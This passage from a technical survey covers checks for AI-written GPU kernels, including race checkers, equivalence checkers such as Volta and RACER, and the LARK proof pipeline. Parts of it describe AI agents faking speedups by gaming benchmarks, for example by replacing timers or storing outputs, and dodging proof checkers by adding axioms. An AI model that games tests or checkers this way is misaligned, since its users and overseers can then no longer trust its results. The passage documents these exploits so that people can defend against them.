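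Rule checks take little compute and give the same result every time, but someone has to know about an exploit before writing a rule against it. The Stanford lab warns that new exploits keep appearing after it patches old ones, and are often harder to detect. Rules against `try` and `pass` also reject legitimate programs, since both have many ordinary uses in Python.

Wafer, a company that evaluates AI-written kernels, runs each kernel repeatedly on the same input and requires the output bits to be identical, a test that doesn't depend on knowing the exploit. This caught a kernel for AMD chips that had requested more shared memory than the hardware allows. The kernel failed without an error message and read whatever data was at the overflowed address, and that data changed between runs. The test would still pass a kernel that gives the same wrong answer every time, like the all-zero softmax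 kernel.

**Model judges** can look for exploits that nobody has written a rule for. SOL-ExecBench uses a language model to examine every submission before running it. Shetty and Jain (2025) built a judge for GSO, a set of code-optimization tasks. Their judge asks GPT-5 for several independent verdicts and takes the majority. It classified an average of 30% of each model's solutions as hacks, including some that had passed the correctness tests. That figure depends on the judge's accuracy, and Shetty and Jain had tuned the judge by checking hundreds of its verdicts by hand.

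Language-model judges can miss faulty kernels and flag sound ones. Lange and colleagues used language models to check kernels for ordinary errors before running them. The models were right about 82% of the time on compilation errors, 80% on memory errors and 73% on wrong numerical results. Each set had only 30 kernels, half of them faulty, so guessing would have scored 50%. Using the models as a first filter still raised the share of valid forward-pass kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%, but a judge that is wrong about a quarter of the time on numerical results can't replace a test. These models are now old, and newer ones should do better. *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, a personal account of METR's kernel challenge, describes how its Claude-based detector mistook legitimate improvements to a kernel for cheating.

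**Human review** comes last, and most evaluators reserve it for the best results. Lin and colleagues require a person to review any solution before it becomes a new baseline. The Stanford lab recommends carefully inspecting every high score, even after all the automatic checks. In a funding request on Manifund, the developer of an independent kernel leaderboard reports having disqualified several impressive results after audits assisted by a model judge. That leaderboard also publishes the agent's full transcript, so outsiders can see how it produced the kernel.

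Reviewing only record results misses smaller false speedups. A kernel that is 10% slower than the baseline but appears 30% faster won't attract attention, and there may be many more of these than dramatic ones. Review is also getting harder. The agents that produced SOL-ExecBench's first baselines could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, so reviewers read fairly high-level code. The leading entries on its public boards are now thousands of lines long.

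A reviewer can find most of the exploits in the count above without understanding all those lines. The code that replaces a timer, hides work on another stream or stores an output is usually in the ordinary program that launches the kernel. That program can be short and plain even when the kernel is impenetrable, and requiring it to be readable would barely reduce speed. Lower precision may occur inside the kernel, but the number formats are often visible there, and a tighter numerical test can help.

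### From benchmarks to production

The false speedups described here occurred in benchmarks, a published collection and training experiments. None came from a kernel that was serving users, so a company can't use them to estimate how often faulty AI-written kernels reach production.

Many of the exploits would soon be exposed in production. A kernel that depends on the reference's leftover answer would return nonsense, because the reference no longer runs before it. A stored output would be wrong for the next request. A replaced timer would not corrupt any results, but the company would notice that its service had not become faster if it timed the whole service with its own clock.

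Faults are more dangerous when the kernel still gives plausible answers to most requests. A kernel with lower precision may fail only on unusually large values, and the diagonal-matrix kernel above could work for months until somebody changed the width of a matrix. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the old kernel available, sending it a sample of real requests and comparing the two outputs. This extends differential testing to real inputs, but only to those that users have already supplied.

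## Data races and memory errors in GPU kernels

Comparing a kernel's output with a reference, even on real requests, reveals a fault only if the fault changes the output in that run. Some faults in GPU code depend on the order in which threads run or on what an earlier program left in memory, so a faulty kernel can match its reference a thousand times.

### Four kinds of fault

A **data race** occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing in the program determines which access comes first. Within a block, barriers provide the order. Call the stretch between one barrier and the next a phase, and let W(s) and R(s) be the sets of addresses that thread s writes and reads in that phase. The block has no races if, in every phase and for every two different threads s and t,

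```
W(s) and W(t) have no address in common
W(s) and R(t) have no address in common
```

Threads in different blocks normally can't wait for each other during a launch, so for them the whole launch counts as one phase.

**Barrier divergence** occurs when some threads of a block reach a barrier and others skip it or reach a different one. Its effect can depend on the chip. Betts, Chong and colleagues (2014), in *The Design and Implementation of a Verification Technique for GPU Kernels*, wrote a small kernel in which each of four threads should reach the same barrier four times, but in different iterations of a nested loop. The kernel left four different results in memory on chips from NVIDIA, AMD, ARM and Intel.

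An **out-of-bounds access** reads or writes outside the memory allocated for a tensor. Vu and Tan found one in a squared-ReLU kernel from flash-linear-attention, a library of Triton kernels. Each block handles 4,096 elements, even if the output has only 64. In that case, the 64 output values are correct, so a test that compares them passes, but the kernel also writes 4,032 values past the end of the output, over whatever is stored there.

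A program uses **uninitialized memory** if it reads a location it hasn't written to. In another of Vu and Tan's cases, each block adds its subtotal to an output cell that the program allocates but never sets to zero. If the cell already contains c, the result is the correct sum plus c. Newly allocated memory often contains zeros during testing, which hides the bug. The false speedups in Sakana's kernels had a similar cause, except that the value left in memory was the correct answer.

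### A missing barrier in 300 lines

Zhang and colleagues, the developers of the LARK verifier, give an example of a race that tests can easily miss. It is a matrix multiplication in about 300 lines of PTX, in which each block consists of a single warp and computes a 16-by-64 tile of the output:

```
for each of 16 slabs:
    copy this thread's share of the slab to shared memory
    barrier
    load the slab from shared memory into registers
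    multiply on the tensor cores
    barrier          # the missing line
```

Without the last barrier, a fast thread can overwrite the slab while a slower thread is still reading it, as in the staging loop described earlier. The slower thread then multiplies a mixture of values from two slabs.

The kernel may still pass every test. The 32 threads must arrive together at each tensor-core instruction, so on a given chip the loads may always finish before any thread's next write. But PTX doesn't guarantee this, because arriving together orders the threads' execution but not their memory accesses. A tighter tolerance wouldn't reveal the race either, since the output is correct whenever the loads finish before the next write.

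Some older kernels without explicit synchronization worked only because the threads of a warp always advanced in lock-step on NVIDIA's chips before the Volta generation. In the manual for *Compute Sanitizer*, a set of checking tools, NVIDIA tells programmers to repair old code that relies on this behavior.

Zhang and colleagues invented this bug as an example of one an AI system could plausibly write. A reviewer would find it only by noticing that something is missing from 300 similar-looking lines.

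### Checkers that watch a run

A dynamic checker records what a kernel does while it runs. Compute Sanitizer contains four of them.

| Tool | What it reports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| memcheck | Out-of-bounds and misaligned accesses | An overflow into a neighbouring buffer |
| racecheck | Accesses to shared memory in no fixed order | Races in global memory |
| initcheck | Reads of uninitialized memory | Shared memory, unless the user selects it |
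| synccheck | Barrier divergence and other misuse of barriers | A thread that never arrives at a warp-level barrier that expects it |

Racecheck looks for conflicting accesses that lack the necessary synchronization, so it can report a missing barrier even when the run's output is correct.

Memcheck can miss a write past the end of a buffer when another buffer is directly after it in memory, because the write lands at a valid address in the second buffer. An option adds padding after each buffer, for example 32 bytes, and memcheck then reports any access to the padding. It can still miss a write that lands beyond the padding.

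All four tools check only the runs they monitor. If a kernel goes out of bounds only for lengths that aren't multiples of 128, they can catch the error only in a run that uses such a length. Vu and Tan found four data races in published kernel libraries, and none of their recorded Compute Sanitizer runs reported any of them. They caution that this result applies only to the configurations they ran.

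### Verifiers that cover every order

A static verifier tries to prove, without running the code, that no ordering of the threads' steps can cause a race. It can't list every ordering, because two threads that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a block can have 1,024 threads.

GPUVerify, the tool that Betts and colleagues built, avoids this problem because a race always involves two threads. So does barrier divergence, which needs one thread that executes the barrier and one that doesn't. It is therefore enough to check two threads, provided they could be any two. The loop that combined subtotals in the CUDA row sum shown earlier makes a good example:

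```
for (int h = 128; h > 0; h /= 2) {
    if (t < h) part[t] += part[t + h];
    __syncthreads();
}
```

GPUVerify's method works like this:

1. Keep only two threads, numbered s and t. Their numbers are unknowns, and the only assumptions are that they differ and are in range.
2. Turn the kernel into an ordinary sequential program that carries out each statement for both threads. A thread that fails a condition such as `t < h` passes through the statement without doing anything.
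3. Record the addresses each thread reads and writes, and add a check that they don't conflict. At a barrier, check that both threads are active or both inactive, then clear the records.
4. Account for the missing threads. They could have written anything to shared memory, so replace its contents at each barrier with unknown values, the same for both threads.
5. Ask a theorem prover whether any values of the unknowns can make a check fail.

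In one round of the loop, thread s reads `part[s]` and `part[s+h]`, and a different thread t writes `part[t]`. They can conflict only if t = s + h, which is impossible because thread t writes only if t is less than h. This argument covers all 32,640 pairs of the 256 threads.

If someone deletes the barrier, consecutive rounds belong to the same phase. Thread 64 writes `part[64]` in the first round and thread 0 reads it in the second, so the prover finds a conflict.

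Betts and colleagues proved that if no pair of threads can fail a check in the reduced program, the full kernel has no races or barrier divergence. They assume that threads can run in any order between barriers, even within a warp, when checking for races, and that the whole block runs in lock-step when checking for divergence. Each assumption is the worst case for the fault being checked, so the result doesn't depend on a chip's warp size.

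Loops make the proof harder, because the prover needs a statement that remains true in every iteration. GPUVerify generates candidate statements and tests them. An early version verified 49 of 70 kernels that its developers had not seen while tuning it. A later version verified all 162 kernels in their collection, but some kernels needed statements written by hand.

Step 4 can cause false alarms. Suppose an earlier phase calculates a different output position for each thread and stores the positions in shared memory. The threads then write to separate places, but GPUVerify has discarded the stored positions and must assume that two of them could be equal. A user can specify that the positions are all different, but this takes work and some understanding of the kernel.

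Faial, a more recent verifier, summarizes the addresses that a kernel's threads access between barriers, then checks the summary for conflicts. Faial also leaves out the stored values, so it can raise the same kind of false alarm when a kernel's addresses depend on data.

A kernel without races can still write out of bounds. LARK models the GPU as having unlimited memory, so a LARK proof doesn't rule out a write past the end of a real buffer, and other tools have to check for that. Vu and Tan mention M2K (2026), which runs a model to see what arguments its CUDA kernels receive, then checks memory safety for varying tensor sizes.

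### A race that doesn't affect the output

LARK found a race in a softmax kernel from llm.c, Andrej Karpathy's project for training language models in plain C and CUDA. The kernel's last pass divides each number in a row by the row's sum. In simplified form, with C as the length of the row and k as the position a thread is working on, it does this:

```
y = out[min(C-1, k)]
if (k < C)  out[k] = y / sum
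```

If k is past the end of the row, the thread reads the last number instead and then discards it. Another thread may be writing that number at the same time. In the case LARK found, thread 0 reads element 50,256 while thread 80 writes it. This is a data race by the definition above, but no output depends on the value read, so comparing the output with a reference could not reveal the race.

LARK rejected the kernel. This is arguably too strict, because the kernel computes the right answer and people stop paying attention to a tool that reports harmless problems. Racecheck has a severity level for hazards that don't affect the program and hides them by default, though NVIDIA still recommends removing them. Racecheck could not have reported this race because `out` is in global memory.

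Rejection is still the better rule for a tool that issues proofs. The race is harmless only because of the `if` on the next line, which somebody may later change. The C++ standard also leaves the behaviour of a program with a data race undefined, so a compiler may assume there are none. Moving the read of `out[k]` inside the `if` is an easy repair that removes the race without changing the results, and LARK verified that version. The rejection means only that LARK has no proof, so an engineer with other bugs to fix could reasonably leave this one until last.

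The strict rule causes bigger problems elsewhere. In some kernels, every thread of a warp stores the same value in the same place, which is harmless but counts as a race. Zhang and colleagues had to rewrite such production kernels so that only one thread stores the value. LARK also rejects kernels whose threads communicate within a phase, and it doesn't support the asynchronous copies used in the fastest H100 kernels. It therefore can't check the producer–consumer designs described at the beginning, which are among the hardest for people to check. Vu and Tan's RACER can handle some asynchronous copies by treating the copied data as unavailable until the kernel has waited for the copy to finish.

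### Why race freedom comes first

A proof about what a kernel computes is much simpler if it can treat the threads as running one after another. This is valid only if the kernel has no races. Suppose an array `a` contains 1 and 2, thread 0 executes `a[0] = a[1]`, and thread 1 executes `a[1] = a[0]`:

| Order | Final contents of the array |
|---|---|
| Thread 0 runs first | 2, 2 |
| Thread 1 runs first | 1, 1 |
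| Both read before either writes | 2, 1 |

A proof that assumes thread 0 runs before thread 1 would show that the array always ends up as 2, 2. This is correct for that order, but the GPU might run the threads in a different order.

Swapping two neighbouring steps from different threads doesn't change the result if neither thread writes anything that the other reads or writes. Repeating such swaps can turn any interleaving into an order where thread 0 finishes the phase first, then thread 1, and so on. The barriers keep the phases in order, so one sequential run gives the same result as all the parallel ones. The idea goes back to Lipton's 1975 work on parallel programs.

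LARK therefore proves race freedom before doing anything else. RACER has the same problem, because it also sets the order in which threads run. If it ran a writer before a reader, a missing barrier would have no visible effect, so it separately records all accesses between barriers and checks them for conflicts. Checking for races first can also save work. An AI agent found the llm.c race for about a tenth of the cost of a full proof of that kernel.

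### AI-written kernels and safer languages

Proving race freedom is often easier than proving that the output is correct. For the AI-generated PTX and CUDA kernels that Zhang and colleagues tested, LARK's fixed, non-AI component produced every race-freedom proof by itself, including those for two operations where no model could complete the rest of the proof. The addresses in these kernels follow regular formulas, which makes conflicts easy to rule out. LARK also rejected all six cases in which Zhang and colleagues deliberately removed or moved a barrier. In ProofWright, language models instead annotate CUDA code so that an existing verifier can prove memory and thread safety.

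Five of ten kernels from production libraries contained addresses too complicated for LARK's automatic method. AI agents completed the race-freedom proof for four of these kernels, and the fifth was the llm.c kernel. None of these experiments measured what share of AI-written kernels contain races.

A programming language can also prevent some races. Triton, for example, prevents those caused by missing barriers, but two Triton blocks can still race by writing to the same output cell.

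*VerifiedGPU*, a small project in the proof language Lean, goes further by making race freedom part of the type system. The type of each statement records which addresses it reads and writes and where the barriers are. The compiler accepts a parallel program only with a proof that no two threads conflict in any phase. The project demonstrates this on one kernel that calculates running totals. It also proves that translating the kernel into WGSL, the language web browsers use for GPU code, preserves the pattern of accesses and barriers. The types don't record the values being read or written, so a kernel that adds up the wrong numbers could still pass.

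An agent working in such a language would learn about the missing barrier in the matrix multiplication before running the kernel. But writing that kernel requires tensor-core instructions, and VerifiedGPU covers only a very small part of WGSL.

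## Checking that two versions compute the same function

A kernel without data races can still add up the wrong numbers. Engineers can check whether an optimized program computes what it should in four ways, which differ mainly in how much a single successful check covers.

| Method | What it examines | What a successful check covers |
|---|---|---|
| Differential testing | The outputs of two programs | The inputs in the test |
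| Equivalence checking | Two programs | Every allowed input |
| Translation validation | One output of a compiler, against its source | Every allowed input, for that one compilation |
| Verified compiler | The compiler itself | Every program it compiles |

A verified compiler is the most convenient of these once somebody has built it, but nobody knows how to prove that a language model will always write correct kernels. Translation validation doesn't need such a proof, because it checks the optimizer's output rather than the optimizer itself. It therefore suits AI optimizers well, even though it is much older than they are.

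### From Pnueli to Alive2

Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation in 1998. A companion paper, *Translation Validation for Synchronous Languages*, applies it to industrial tools that generate C code, with a fully automatic check after every run. More sophisticated optimizations make the check both harder and more necessary. In *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (2000), Necula extended the method to the GNU C compiler by comparing its intermediate code before and after each pass. His validator identified the changes with a few heuristics, without help from the optimizer.

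The alternative is to write a compiler designed for verification from the start, such as CompCert. Lopes and Regehr say in *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases* that verifying an existing compiler like GCC or LLVM is impractical because recovering the high-level algorithms from so much low-level code is too difficult.

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) brought translation validation to LLVM. The tool translates the original and optimized versions of a function into logical formulas, then uses a constraint solver to search for an input on which the optimized version behaves incorrectly. The researchers ran it on LLVM's unit tests and found 47 new bugs, 28 of which LLVM's developers had fixed by the time the paper appeared.

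### When a compiler may change the result

Alive2 doesn't require strict equivalence, because compilers often change a program's meaning in permitted ways, as Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1*. Take this rewrite, where x is a signed 32-bit integer in C:

```
before:  x + 1 > x
after:   true
```

If x is 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, x + 1 overflows. Most processors would wrap around to a negative number, which makes the comparison `x + 1 > x` false. But the C standard leaves signed overflow undefined, so the compiler may assume it never happens and replace the comparison with `true`.

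The rewritten program is a **refinement** of the original. In LLVM, this means that the following holds for every input:

- If the original triggers immediate undefined behaviour, for example by dividing by zero, the new version may do anything.
- If the original returns *poison*, LLVM's marker for the result of an error such as a forbidden overflow, the new version may return any value but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.
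- If the original returns an ordinary value, the new version must return the same value.

Refinement works in only one direction. A compiler that replaced `true` with `x + 1 > x` would introduce an overflow that the original didn't have.

Alive2 unrolls each loop a fixed number of times, so it can miss a bug that appears only in a later iteration. It also checks one integer width at a time, and the solver may time out on simple-looking arithmetic. For example, with unsigned 32-bit integers, `(x / y) * y <= x` is always true if y isn't zero, but Alive2 couldn't confirm this in two hours.

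### Trivet: language models write the proofs

*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Trivet, a tool built to fill these gaps. Trivet states the refinement as a theorem in the proof language Lean and splits it into cases according to where undefined behaviour can occur. It proves the routine cases automatically and leaves the rest to GPT-5.5. At the same time, it asks the model for a counterexample. Lean checks the result either way, so a mistake by the model can waste time but not produce a false proof.

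One of the loops in the study divides n by a, then repeatedly subtracts b from the result x and counts the subtractions in q. The optimized version simply divides n by a·b. To prove this for any number of rounds, the model has to find a statement that stays true throughout the loop (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down):

```
q + ⌊x/b⌋ = ⌊n/(a·b)⌋
```

Each round adds 1 to q and lowers ⌊x/b⌋ by 1, so q + ⌊x/b⌋ doesn't change. The loop stops when x is smaller than b. ⌊x/b⌋ is then zero, so q is the answer.

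Liao and colleagues tried Trivet on 148 LLVM rewrites, half of them valid. It proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the others. It failed on a rewrite that looks harmless:

```
before:  a = 0; repeat n times: a = a + x; return a
after:   return x * n
```

If n is zero and x is poison, the loop never uses x and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison. None of the model's five proposed counterexamples exposed the fault.

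Trivet took 11 minutes on average to prove a valid rewrite without loops. Its prepared structure cut the average cost from $13.23 to $1.47 on the rewrites that GPT-5.5 could also prove without it. Alive2 proved only 20 of the 30 valid loop-free rewrites with a fixed integer width, but Liao and colleagues had chosen half of those 30 because Alive2 struggled with them. Alive2 proved each of the other 15 in under a second, while Trivet typically took almost eight minutes. Compiler developers would therefore do best to try Alive2 first and use Trivet for the rewrites Alive2 can't prove. Neither result is much evidence about GPU kernels, since Trivet handles only integers and doesn't support memory operations.

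### Running a kernel on symbols

Most machine learning kernels have a property that makes them easier to check than ordinary programs. Once the tensor sizes are fixed, the numbers in the tensors don't affect which addresses a thread uses or how often a loop runs. A checker can therefore run the whole kernel without knowing those numbers:

1. Replace every number in the input tensors with a symbol, such as x0 or x1.
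2. Run the kernel and its reference. Each arithmetic instruction builds an expression instead of calculating a number.
3. Collect the expression that each program has stored in each output cell.
4. Subtract one expression from the other and decide whether the difference is zero for all values of the symbols.

If one program stores (x + y)² and the other stores x² + 2xy + y², the difference simplifies to zero, so the two values are equal for every x and y.

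Vu and Tan demonstrate the method on an old bug in vLLM. It concerns rotary embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in the token's vector. A pair (a, b) becomes (a·c − b·s, a·s + b·c), where c and s are the cosine and sine of an angle that depends on the position. The language model GPT-J pairs neighbouring numbers, while GPT-NeoX pairs each number in the first half of the vector with one in the second half. vLLM used the NeoX pairing for GPT-J. For a vector of four numbers, the first output cell contains:

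```
reference (GPT-J pairs):    c0*x0 - s0*x1
vLLM's kernel (NeoX pairs): c0*x0 - s0*x2
difference:                 s0*(x1 - x2)
```

RACER, Vu and Tan's checker, sets s0 and x1 to 1 and x2 to 0. The difference is then 1, which proves that the two kernels compute different functions.

The formula also shows that the bug has no effect if x1 equals x2, or if s0 is zero, as it is for the first token of a text, which isn't rotated. The example explains the method well, but the error is generally large for other tokens, so an ordinary test against an independent reference would have caught it.

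### Volta and proofs over the real numbers

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. Volta accepts kernels whose thread count and tensor sizes are fixed, whose branches and addresses don't depend on the tensors' values, and whose threads coordinate only through barriers. These conditions allow most matrix multiplications, convolutions and attention kernels, but exclude sorting, where each comparison determines the next step, and the producer–consumer kernels described at the beginning.

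Volta runs the threads in a fixed order and checks for races and deadlocks. Driscoll and colleagues proved, with the proof assistant Agda, that if there are none, any other order would give the same expressions.

Their main example is softmax. For two inputs, the plain version and the version used in FlashAttention compute the first output as follows, where M is the larger input:

```
plain:           e^x0 / (e^x0 + e^x1)
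FlashAttention:  e^(x0-M) / (e^(x0-M) + e^(x1-M))
```

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second fraction by e^M gives the first, so the two are equal over the real numbers.

Volta guarantees soundness and completeness. Soundness means that if Volta reports two kernels as equivalent, they give the same outputs for all real inputs. Completeness means that if it reports a difference, the outputs differ for some real input. Completeness rules out a checker that always answers "different", which would be sound but useless.

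Completeness requires a reliable way to decide whether an expression is zero. This is easy for polynomials, because a polynomial is zero everywhere only if all its coefficients are zero. Driscoll and colleagues extended the rule to sums like

```
p1(x)*e^h1(x) + p2(x)*e^h2(x) + ...
```

where each p and h is a polynomial and no two exponents differ by just a constant. Such a sum is zero everywhere only if every p is zero. To see why, divide the sum by its fastest-growing exponential. As x grows, the other terms shrink towards zero, so they can't cancel the polynomial that remains. The printed proof instead picks the exponent with the largest leading coefficient, which would wrongly choose 2x over x², but the theorem is still correct.

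The completeness proof doesn't cover maximums or exponentials inside exponentials, although Volta can handle some of both. Volta doesn't support square roots, so it can't check RMSNorm.

Volta proved that Boehm's faster matrix multiplications are equivalent to the simplest one, and that several FlashAttention kernels are equivalent to plain attention, in under three minutes per kernel. It also verified the AI-written convolution from Stanford and three matrix multiplications by Claude Code. In each case it compared only the first block of threads. Boehm's 4,096-by-4,096 result has 4,096 tiles of 64 by 64, so this covers only one of them. All the blocks run the same code, so a fault in one will usually appear in the others, but a kernel may handle an incomplete tile at the edge of a matrix differently.

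Volta works with real numbers, so it can accept regrouped sums without a tolerance, but it also misses serious numerical problems. If both softmax inputs are 100, e^100 is too large for FP32, so the plain version divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN, while the FlashAttention version correctly returns 0.5. Volta also treats conversions between number formats as having no effect, so its proof for the Stanford convolution doesn't show whether the switch to 16 bits was acceptable.

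### The 82 bugs that RACER found

RACER (Vu and Tan, October 2026) applies the same basic method to all the blocks of a launch, and to programs that launch several kernels. If two output cells contain the same formula with different input symbols, RACER reuses one proof for both. In one linear-attention kernel, 16 proofs covered 8,192 cells. If its algebra software can't simplify a difference to zero, RACER substitutes exact fractions for the symbols, and then uses the Z3 solver to search for an input on which the two programs give different outputs.

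Vu and Tan ran RACER on 2,408 production kernels. It proved 1,698 equivalent to a reference in at least one configuration, with no sign of a fault in the others it tried. Another 197 showed a possible bug, 14 ran out of time, and RACER rejected 499 without running them. After reviewing the suspicious cases, Vu and Tan counted 82 distinct bugs in 23 libraries. Of these, 76 were new, and 41 of the new ones have been confirmed. Developers fixed 29 and acknowledged four, and independent contributors validated eight. The study doesn't separate AI-written kernels from human-written ones.

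Vu and Tan identify four blind spots of differential testing:

- **Rare inputs.** The attorch library's hardshrink function should replace every number between −0.5 and 0.5 with zero, including the endpoints. It leaves exactly 0.5 unchanged, and a random test will almost never generate that number.
- **Hidden inputs.** The result may depend on something the test never varies, such as what an earlier program left in memory.
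- **Unchecked outputs.** The kernel may return the right tensor but also overwrite memory that the test doesn't look at.
- **Errors below the tolerance.** The InstanceNorm bug described earlier is one of these.

They then asked how many of the 82 bugs other methods could find. Their hypothetical "ideal tester" has an independent reference and the right launch configuration, and it tries every possible tensor.

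| Why tests can miss the bug | Bugs | Ideal tester | compute-sanitizer | Volta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare inputs | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden inputs | 11 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Unchecked outputs | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Errors below the tolerance | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other reasons | 52 | 40 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 82 | 47 | 18 | 9 |

The four blind spots account for only 30 of the bugs. The existing tests missed most of the rest because they skipped the relevant code, repeated its mistake or never compared the results. A good reference and the right configuration would have been enough to catch 40 of them. Better testing is therefore worth the effort even for a company that also uses a symbolic checker.

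RACER's comparison of outputs exposed 41 of the bugs, and its checks for races and memory errors exposed another 35. Vu and Tan found the remaining six by reading kernels for which RACER's results were inconclusive.

The table can't show which tool is best, because Vu and Tan found every bug in it with RACER. It leaves out any bug that RACER missed but Volta would have caught, as well as most bugs in the 499 kernels that RACER rejected. Volta scored low largely because it doesn't support some instructions, which stopped it in 41 cases. A fairer comparison would run every tool on bugs from another source, such as developers' bug reports.

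### One output for every input

A differential test checks every output cell on a few inputs. In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) instead check a few output cells for every input. They expected this to work because a bug triggered only by rare inputs still tends to affect many cells. Their tool, Dirigo, can compare CUDA code directly with a PyTorch reference.

They tried it on 6,988 kernels from Sakana AI's February 2025 release, all of which had passed differential tests on KernelBench's Level 2 tasks.

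| Result | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Faulty | 600 |
| No fault in the cells checked | 3,341 |
| Out of time | 1,175 |
| Not supported | 1,872 |

Dirigo found a wrong output value in 226 of the faulty kernels, and in 218 of these the first cell it checked was wrong. The other 374 broke CUDA's rules, for example through races or out-of-bounds accesses. Biberstein and colleagues also checked every output cell of 1,646 kernels, but they estimate that doing so for one other kernel would take seven years.

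One faulty kernel was supposed to add up 64 numbers in parallel, but its loop stopped one step early and added only 32. The test missed this because the next operation was GELU, which turns strongly negative numbers into almost exactly zero. With the benchmark's inputs, the full sum and the half sum were both strongly negative, so the final results differed by at most 0.0005 in a simulation of 400,000 outputs, within the tolerance of 0.01. Dirigo's solver can choose positive numbers, for which the two sums give clearly different results.

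The 600 faulty kernels are 8.6% of the 6,988 that had passed the tests, or 15% of those for which Dirigo gave a definite result. This is strong evidence that KernelBench's tests were too weak, but it isn't an error rate for current AI systems, because the models that wrote these kernels are long out of date and the collection contains many near-duplicates. Just three tasks account for 135 of the faulty kernels. The count could also be too low, because Dirigo reported 221 more differences that Biberstein and colleagues couldn't confirm by running the real programs.

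*Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker* (Taneja, St. John and Serrino, 2026) describes an early tool that compares PyTorch or Triton programs before the compiler turns them into PTX. The tool proved 16 optimized KernelBench kernels equivalent to their baselines and confirmed bugs in two kernels that had passed numerical tests. It works only on kernels without loops, so for now it is useful mainly for simple operations.

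### What an "equivalent" verdict leaves open

Real arithmetic can make a checker too strict as well as too lenient. FlashAttention-4 calculates some exponentials with a polynomial, which is never exactly equal to the exponential, so a strict checker would reject it. Biberstein and colleagues let users declare an approximation acceptable, and their experiments treated two common formulas for GELU as the same function. One of the bugs that Taneja and colleagues found was a constant with too few digits, which caused an error about a hundredth of a typical tolerance. Whether this is a bug depends on the accuracy the user needs. A symbolic proof therefore works best together with a numerical check like numoracle's, which can detect excessive rounding error in a kernel whose algebra is correct.

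Each proof from Volta, RACER or Dirigo also applies only to fixed tensor sizes. A kernel proven correct for 4,096 tokens may fail for 4,097. This limit matters less for AI-written kernels specialized for one size, as long as the software never uses them for any other. A kernel that must accept any size needs either a more general proof or a separate check for each size in use.

The result of the check also depends on the reference. Some of Vu and Tan's references came from AI agents. In other cases, they compared a kernel with another configuration of itself, which can miss a mistake that both configurations share.

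Finally, these tools often give no answer. RACER gave none for 21% of its kernels and Dirigo for 27%, for reasons that include unusual synchronization and addresses that depend on the data. If a company insisted on a proof anyway, agents would have to avoid every instruction the checker doesn't support, which can make the kernels much slower, as it did in the Triton-to-PTX experiment described earlier. If the company accepts kernels with an "unknown" verdict instead, someone has to investigate them. The six bugs that Vu and Tan found by hand were all in such kernels. RACER's unresolved expressions showed them where to start, but they still had to read the code.

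## Proofs written by AI agents and what people must still trust

Volta, RACER and similar checkers follow fixed procedures, so they cannot handle kernels their developers didn't plan for. An AI agent can search for a proof more freely, and its mistakes do no harm if a separate program checks every step, as with Trivet.

Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2025), in *ProofWright*, give a small example. ReLU should return max(0, x), but a kernel might instead calculate (x + |x|)/2. An agent proved that the two formulas agree:

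```
if x < 0:   |x| = -x,  so (x + |x|)/2 = 0 = max(0, x)
if x >= 0:  |x| = x,   so (x + |x|)/2 = x = max(0, x)
```

The agent wrote the argument in Rocq, a proof assistant, which checked that each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. If the agent had forgotten the negative case, Rocq would have rejected the proof. Lean and HOL Light, two other proof assistants, work in much the same way, with a small core program that must approve every theorem. The cryptographer Bernstein (2026) observes that people with enough confidence in such software happily let language models write proofs.

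A proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, so people have to read the statement and everything it refers to, even if they never look at the proof. A proof's **trust boundary** is the set of assumptions it depends on that people must check by other means. If the agent also chooses the statement, the agent's understanding of the task becomes one of those assumptions. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) makes the same point about code in SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs. It calls the separation between specification and implementation complete for a hash map whose specification a human wrote.

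An agent can also try to get around the checker. Lean and HOL Light have placeholders for missing proofs and let users declare any statement an axiom. The evaluation program in *s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of proof writing, therefore compares the list of axioms before and after each answer. It also checks that the answer is a single valid expression, so that an agent can't add extra commands.

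### How LARK verifies a kernel

LARK, which Zhang and colleagues presented in November 2026, fixes the statement before the agent sees the kernel. For a kernel K and a PyTorch reference R, it says:

```
for every allowed input x
and every machine state s that holds x where the task says it should be:
    K, started in s, finishes without a fault,
    and the output region then contains R(x)
```

Since s can be any such state, a kernel whose result depends on leftovers in memory has no proof. The process has five steps:

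1. **Model the machine.** Before any kernel arrives, people and agents define in Lean what a GPU's registers and memories contain and what each operation does to them. LARK's developers then ran each operation on a real GPU with random inputs and compared the results. This exposed a definition that calculated e^x where the hardware calculates 2^x.
2. **Translate the kernel.** A fixed program, not an agent, converts the kernel into Lean data. Another program converts the data back into text, which must match the original byte for byte. For PTX, the program people have to trust is then the 320-line one that writes the text, instead of the 1,405-line one that reads it.
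3. **Prove race freedom**, as described earlier.
4. **Divide the kernel into segments.** The translated kernel is a long list of instructions and jumps. An agent rewrites it as a structured program with loops and proves that this has the same effect.
5. **Prove equivalence.** Agents prove that the structured program computes what the reference defines.

The matrix multiplication with the missing barrier shows why the fourth step is useful. In the corrected PTX, nothing corresponds directly to "the sum so far", only four registers per thread and a jump back to a label. Once the agent has turned the jump into a loop of 16 rounds, it can show that the following is true after k rounds:

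```
C[i][j] = sum of A[i][p] * B[p][j] for all p < 16*k
```

Each round adds the next 16 products, so after 16 rounds C holds the sum of all 256. A mistake in the agent's rewriting makes the proof in step 4 fail, so nobody needs to review the rewriting. For a FlashAttention kernel, skipping the segments raised total input tokens by 29%, because the agent had to prove facts about the same loop body repeatedly. For two shorter kernels, skipping them used fewer tokens.

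### What the agents proved and what it cost

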